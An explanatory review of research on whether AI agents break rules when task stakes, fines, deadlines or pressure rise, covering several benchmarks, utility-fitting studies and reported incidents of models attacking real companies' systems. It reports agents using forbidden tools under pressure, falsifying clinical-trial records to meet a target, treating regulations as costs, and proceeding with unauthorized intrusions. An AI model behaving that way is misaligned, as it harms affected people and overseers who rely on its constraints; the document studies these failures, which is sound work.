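In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) describe a test that keeps the importance of a rule fixed while raising the value of the task. So far they have run it only on small neural networks, which they trained at task stakes between 0 and 3 and tested at stakes up to 6. Networks that learned to repeat their own rewarded actions never broke the rule within the trained range, but at stakes of 6, one broke it 69% of the time and another 83%. Two networks that learned to predict which action would be rewarded broke it only 8% and 9% of the time. A network that never breaks a rule in testing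 can therefore break it at higher stakes, depending on how it was trained.

Raising the stakes changes the numbers in the prompt, and that alone can change a language model's answer. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that changing the units moved one model's rate of cooperation by 64 percentage points, and that five models often moved in opposite directions. An expected-utility maximizer would ignore a change of units. A good test therefore needs a control that multiplies every payoff, including the penalty for a violation, by the same amount.

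### Fines, deadlines and pressure

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked 12 language models to buy toner cartridges for a company. An environmental regulation in the models' instructions required a certified vendor. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions mentioned no fine, ten of the models picked a certified vendor every time.

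The experimenters then added one of three levels of enforcement: an "unlikely" audit with a $2,400 fine, a "possible" audit with a $4,800 fine, or a "likely" audit with a $7,200 fine. At the lowest level, five models still complied every time, but Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%. It returned to 100% at the highest level. With about 25 trials in each condition, these changes are too large to be due to chance.

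Gemini's choices follow the company's costs. Breaking the rule saves $2,400, which exceeds the expected fine when an audit is unlikely but not when a large fine is likely. This suggests the model treated the regulation as a business expense once it knew the fine. A fixed penalty doesn't easily explain the initial drop in compliance, because adding a fine should make a violation less attractive. The model may have assumed stricter enforcement until the prompt described it as weak. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to a study of daycare centres, where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a fee.

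The experiment doesn't separate the three representations, because it changes the size of the fine and the chance of an audit together and keeps the saving at $2,400. The clearest sign that models trade compliance for results comes from deadlines. The uncertified vendors delivered in two or three days and the certified ones in seven or eight, so urgency gave the models more reason not to comply. In one condition, the prompt described the regulation without telling anyone to follow it and mentioned the smallest fine. When the user said the order was urgent, no model complied more than 9% of the time. Adding an instruction to obey all laws regardless of what the user asked brought Qwen 3.5 Flash back to 100% compliance, but three models still never complied.

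*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) raised the pressure in smaller steps. It gave each model two tools for the same job, one safe and one that the model's instructions forbade. The safe tool always returned an error, so the model could keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. The model received up to 12 messages, each adding pressure through a nearer deadline, a larger loss or a more senior sender. A lexicographic agent would never have used the forbidden tool, because it could always give up.

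On average, the 12 models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and in 46.9% by the end. OpenAI's o3 rose from 2.2% to 10.5%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 3.7% to 77.8%. A penalty would predict such a rise, but the scoring could also produce one, because the final score counts a scenario as a failure if the model used the tool at any point. An agent with a constant 5% chance of using it at each of the 13 levels would reach 49% without responding to pressure. The pressure messages do seem to have had some effect, because for some models more than 90% of the misuse came immediately after one.

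The shape of the increase is also hard to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures had nearly reached their maximum by the fourth level, while GPT-4o's rose steadily. A steady rise could mean that a model weighs the rule against the pressure, but it could also come from averaging many scenarios in which the model abruptly starts to fail at different levels.

Models can also take pressure as a hint about what the user wants to hear. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), seven models chose between smaller immediate rewards and larger delayed ones. A sentence about pressure raised their discount rate, a measure of impatience, 2.8-fold when it came in a new conversation and 12.6-fold when it followed an earlier answer. The paper attributes this difference to models taking a repeated question as a request for a different answer. PropensityBench keeps all its messages in one conversation,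 so it may have measured some of this effect. But repetition can't fully explain the effect of pressure, because when Okamoto and colleagues only asked models to double-check a compliant choice, the models kept to it 80% to 100% of the time.

PropensityBench also reports an effect unrelated to the stakes. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name, o4-mini's misuse rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. The tool's function hadn't changed, and the instructions still named it and warned against it. An agent weighing the consequences of a violation would have had no reason to choose differently.

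### Benchmarks that count violations

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which an agent can meet a performance target only by breaking a rule. In one, the agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. The other 25 have a lab result of 10.5, just above the cut-off of 10. The agent can report the shortfall or alter the records. MiniMax M2.7 treated the 25 results as probable data-entry errors and overwrote them all.

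Among the 12 newer models tested in the May 2026 revision, violation rates ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. The benchmark doesn't vary how much the target is worth, so Claude's zero violations in 80 runs could reflect a lexicographic priority, a large penalty or a strict risk limit.

Each scenario has two versions, one that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only makes clear that reaching it would be good. Across all models, 50 pairs of runs had a violation only under the order, and 30 had one only under the softer wording. If the order simply made the target more valuable, violations only under the softer wording should be rare. Context can matter more than wording. In two scenarios with nearly the same data-analysis task, models broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal.

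Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own violations. Of the 11 models that had committed any, seven recognized at least 82% of theirs as unethical. Ignorance of the rule is therefore unlikely to explain most of these cases.

In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent told to keep working breaks more rules. In each of their 97 office scenarios, the agent can finish the job only by breaking a rule, and the person who assigned the job has left. Some scenarios involve payments that lack an approval, and others involve mailboxes that must be preserved for a lawsuit. To make agents persistent, the experimenters told them to see the task through and sent them back to work up to six times if they stopped early.

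| Where the agent finds the rule | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

These figures are averages over 12 models with downloadable weights. In the persistent runs, 98.3% of document-rule violations came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. A reminder without the instruction to finish had almost no effect, so the extra violations seem to come from the instruction, not from repetition. That would fit an agent that trades the rule against the task, if the instruction makes finishing more valuable.

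The larger difference, between the two rows, doesn't fit this kind of trade. The rule, the task and the harm are the same in both rows, so an agent with a fixed penalty for the violation would behave the same way in both. Lee and colleagues suggest that models give more weight to rules they receive as instructions.

Whether gpt-oss-120b followed rules depended heavily on the setting. It always complied when a regulation in its instructions required a certified vendor, with or without the small fine. In the office scenarios, it broke 12.9% of the rules that came from the user and 64.9% of those in documents, and persistence raised the rate for documents to 89.7%. A single utility penalty for breaking rules can't describe this model. A designer would need at least a separate penalty for each source of rules.

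### Do language models have a utility to trade with?

A model can give in to pressure without having a stable utility function. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for one directly. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and modelled the probability that a model prefers x to y as

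P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the gap between the utilities into a probability, using the normal distribution.

This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models showed cyclic preferences like the job candidate's in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues used the fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates, including one at which GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

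This is the strongest evidence that language models become more like expected-utility maximizers as they grow, but it is weak evidence about whether they have inviolable constraints. Each model had to answer "A" or "B", so it couldn't decline to trade. Because the list of outcomes was finite, a utility function could fit the answers well even if the model had lexicographic priorities. The exchange rates also rely on modeling the utility of N units of a good as a·ln(N) + b. When a is positive, this has no upper limit, so enough of one good must outweigh any fixed amount of another. A test for lexicographic priority would have to offer lotteries with smaller and smaller chances of a violation.

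Later studies have questioned whether the preferences are as coherent as they look. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one against the same alternative. GPT-5.4 did so across all seven versions in 41.3% of comparisons, and in 58.6% when it could reason before answering. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%. The test is strict, since one small drop in how often the model chooses a better version counts as a failure, but the results don't suggest that larger models are more coherent.

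Goldstein's undated paper *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, which treats GPT-4 as a current model, argues that language models can't avoid some cyclic preferences. A model picks the answer most likely to follow the prompt, which isn't necessarily the most valuable option. Suppose it gives equal probability to three rankings: X over Y over Z, Y over Z over X, and Z over X over Y. Asked about each pair separately, it will find X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X each twice as likely as the reverse, so its answers will form a cycle. Goldstein accepts that a model may avoid this within one conversation, where it can see its earlier choices. The argument doesn't show how common cycles are. The 2025 measurements suggest that they are rare among fixed outcomes, but the 2026 results show that they are easier to find when someone varies the outcomes.

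Even when a model's choices are coherent, they may not guide what it does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94% of seven models' unseen choices. They then told the models that if their essay, translation or other text won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges preferred the text written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the text written after urging the models to do well 76.8% of the time. How a model trades a rule against results when choosing between "A" and "B" may therefore not predict when it would break that rule during a task.

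Results also depend on how researchers measure preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from choices under uncertainty predict models' actions much better than the preferences the models state. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that no single stable utility, measured in dollars, could reproduce models' numerical judgments.

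### When an agent decides the rule does not apply

A model can also violate a constraint without trading it for results. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Claude Opus 4.7, the model with no violations in Li and colleagues' benchmark, recognized that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

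None of the three representations will stop an agent that wrongly puts the risk near zero, because all three rely on the agent's own estimate of it.

Claude Mythos 5's case is less clear. The model repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, and other copies were much more likely to recognize the same evidence as real when they saw it without the earlier context. But clearer evidence barely changed the model's actions until the evidence left no room for doubt. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless as well as biased, so it may have been partly trading a constraint for results.

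### Why this does not show drift caused by coherence

To support the theoretical case for drift, an experiment would have to follow a model over time and show that it started trading its constraint for results because its preferences became more coherent. None of these studies does that. Mazeika and colleagues compared the coherence of different models but didn't test whether the more coherent ones broke more rules. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found that violations fell in five and rose in four. The only changes clearly larger than chance were increases, from 40.0% to 62.8% for Grok and from 6.3% to 21.2% for GPT. But each new model was also trained differently from its predecessor, and nobody measured whether it was more coherent.

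Training rewards are a simpler explanation. Brennan and colleagues taught small networks to follow a rule, then moved them to an environment that rewarded only the task. Networks that learned to predict rewards from the newest example alone broke the rule more than 97% of the time after an average of 3.5 exposures to each situation. A similar network that kept training on its whole history broke it 12% of the time after 21 exposures. Nobody exploited these networks, and they didn't have to repair an inconsistency. They lost the rule because the new rewards favored breaking it, and how quickly they lost it depended on what they were still training on.

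Their theoretical model also gives a reason to doubt that selection always produces maximizers. Suppose the environment rewards doing the task 80% of the time and following the rule 20% of the time, and only agents that take the rewarded action are copied. An agent that always does the task is rewarded most often. But if every copy faces the same situation, a population of such agents dies out the first time following the rule is rewarded. The population grows fastest when 80% of the copies do the task and 20% follow the rule, even though copies then take the rewarded action only 68% of the time on average.

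Anthropic investigated the biased reasoning in its incidents and didn't find a training cause. The behavior appeared during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on, and it has generally declined in newer models. This is weak evidence against a steady drift, at least for that failure.

Brennan and colleagues propose repeating their experiment on a language model, with people's judgments as the reward in one phase and task completion alone in the other, while varying the stakes. To test whether coherence causes drift, researchers would need to add a group of models trained to make consistent choices but never rewarded for breaking the rule. If those models began to break it when the stakes were high enough, rewards for violations could not explain the change.
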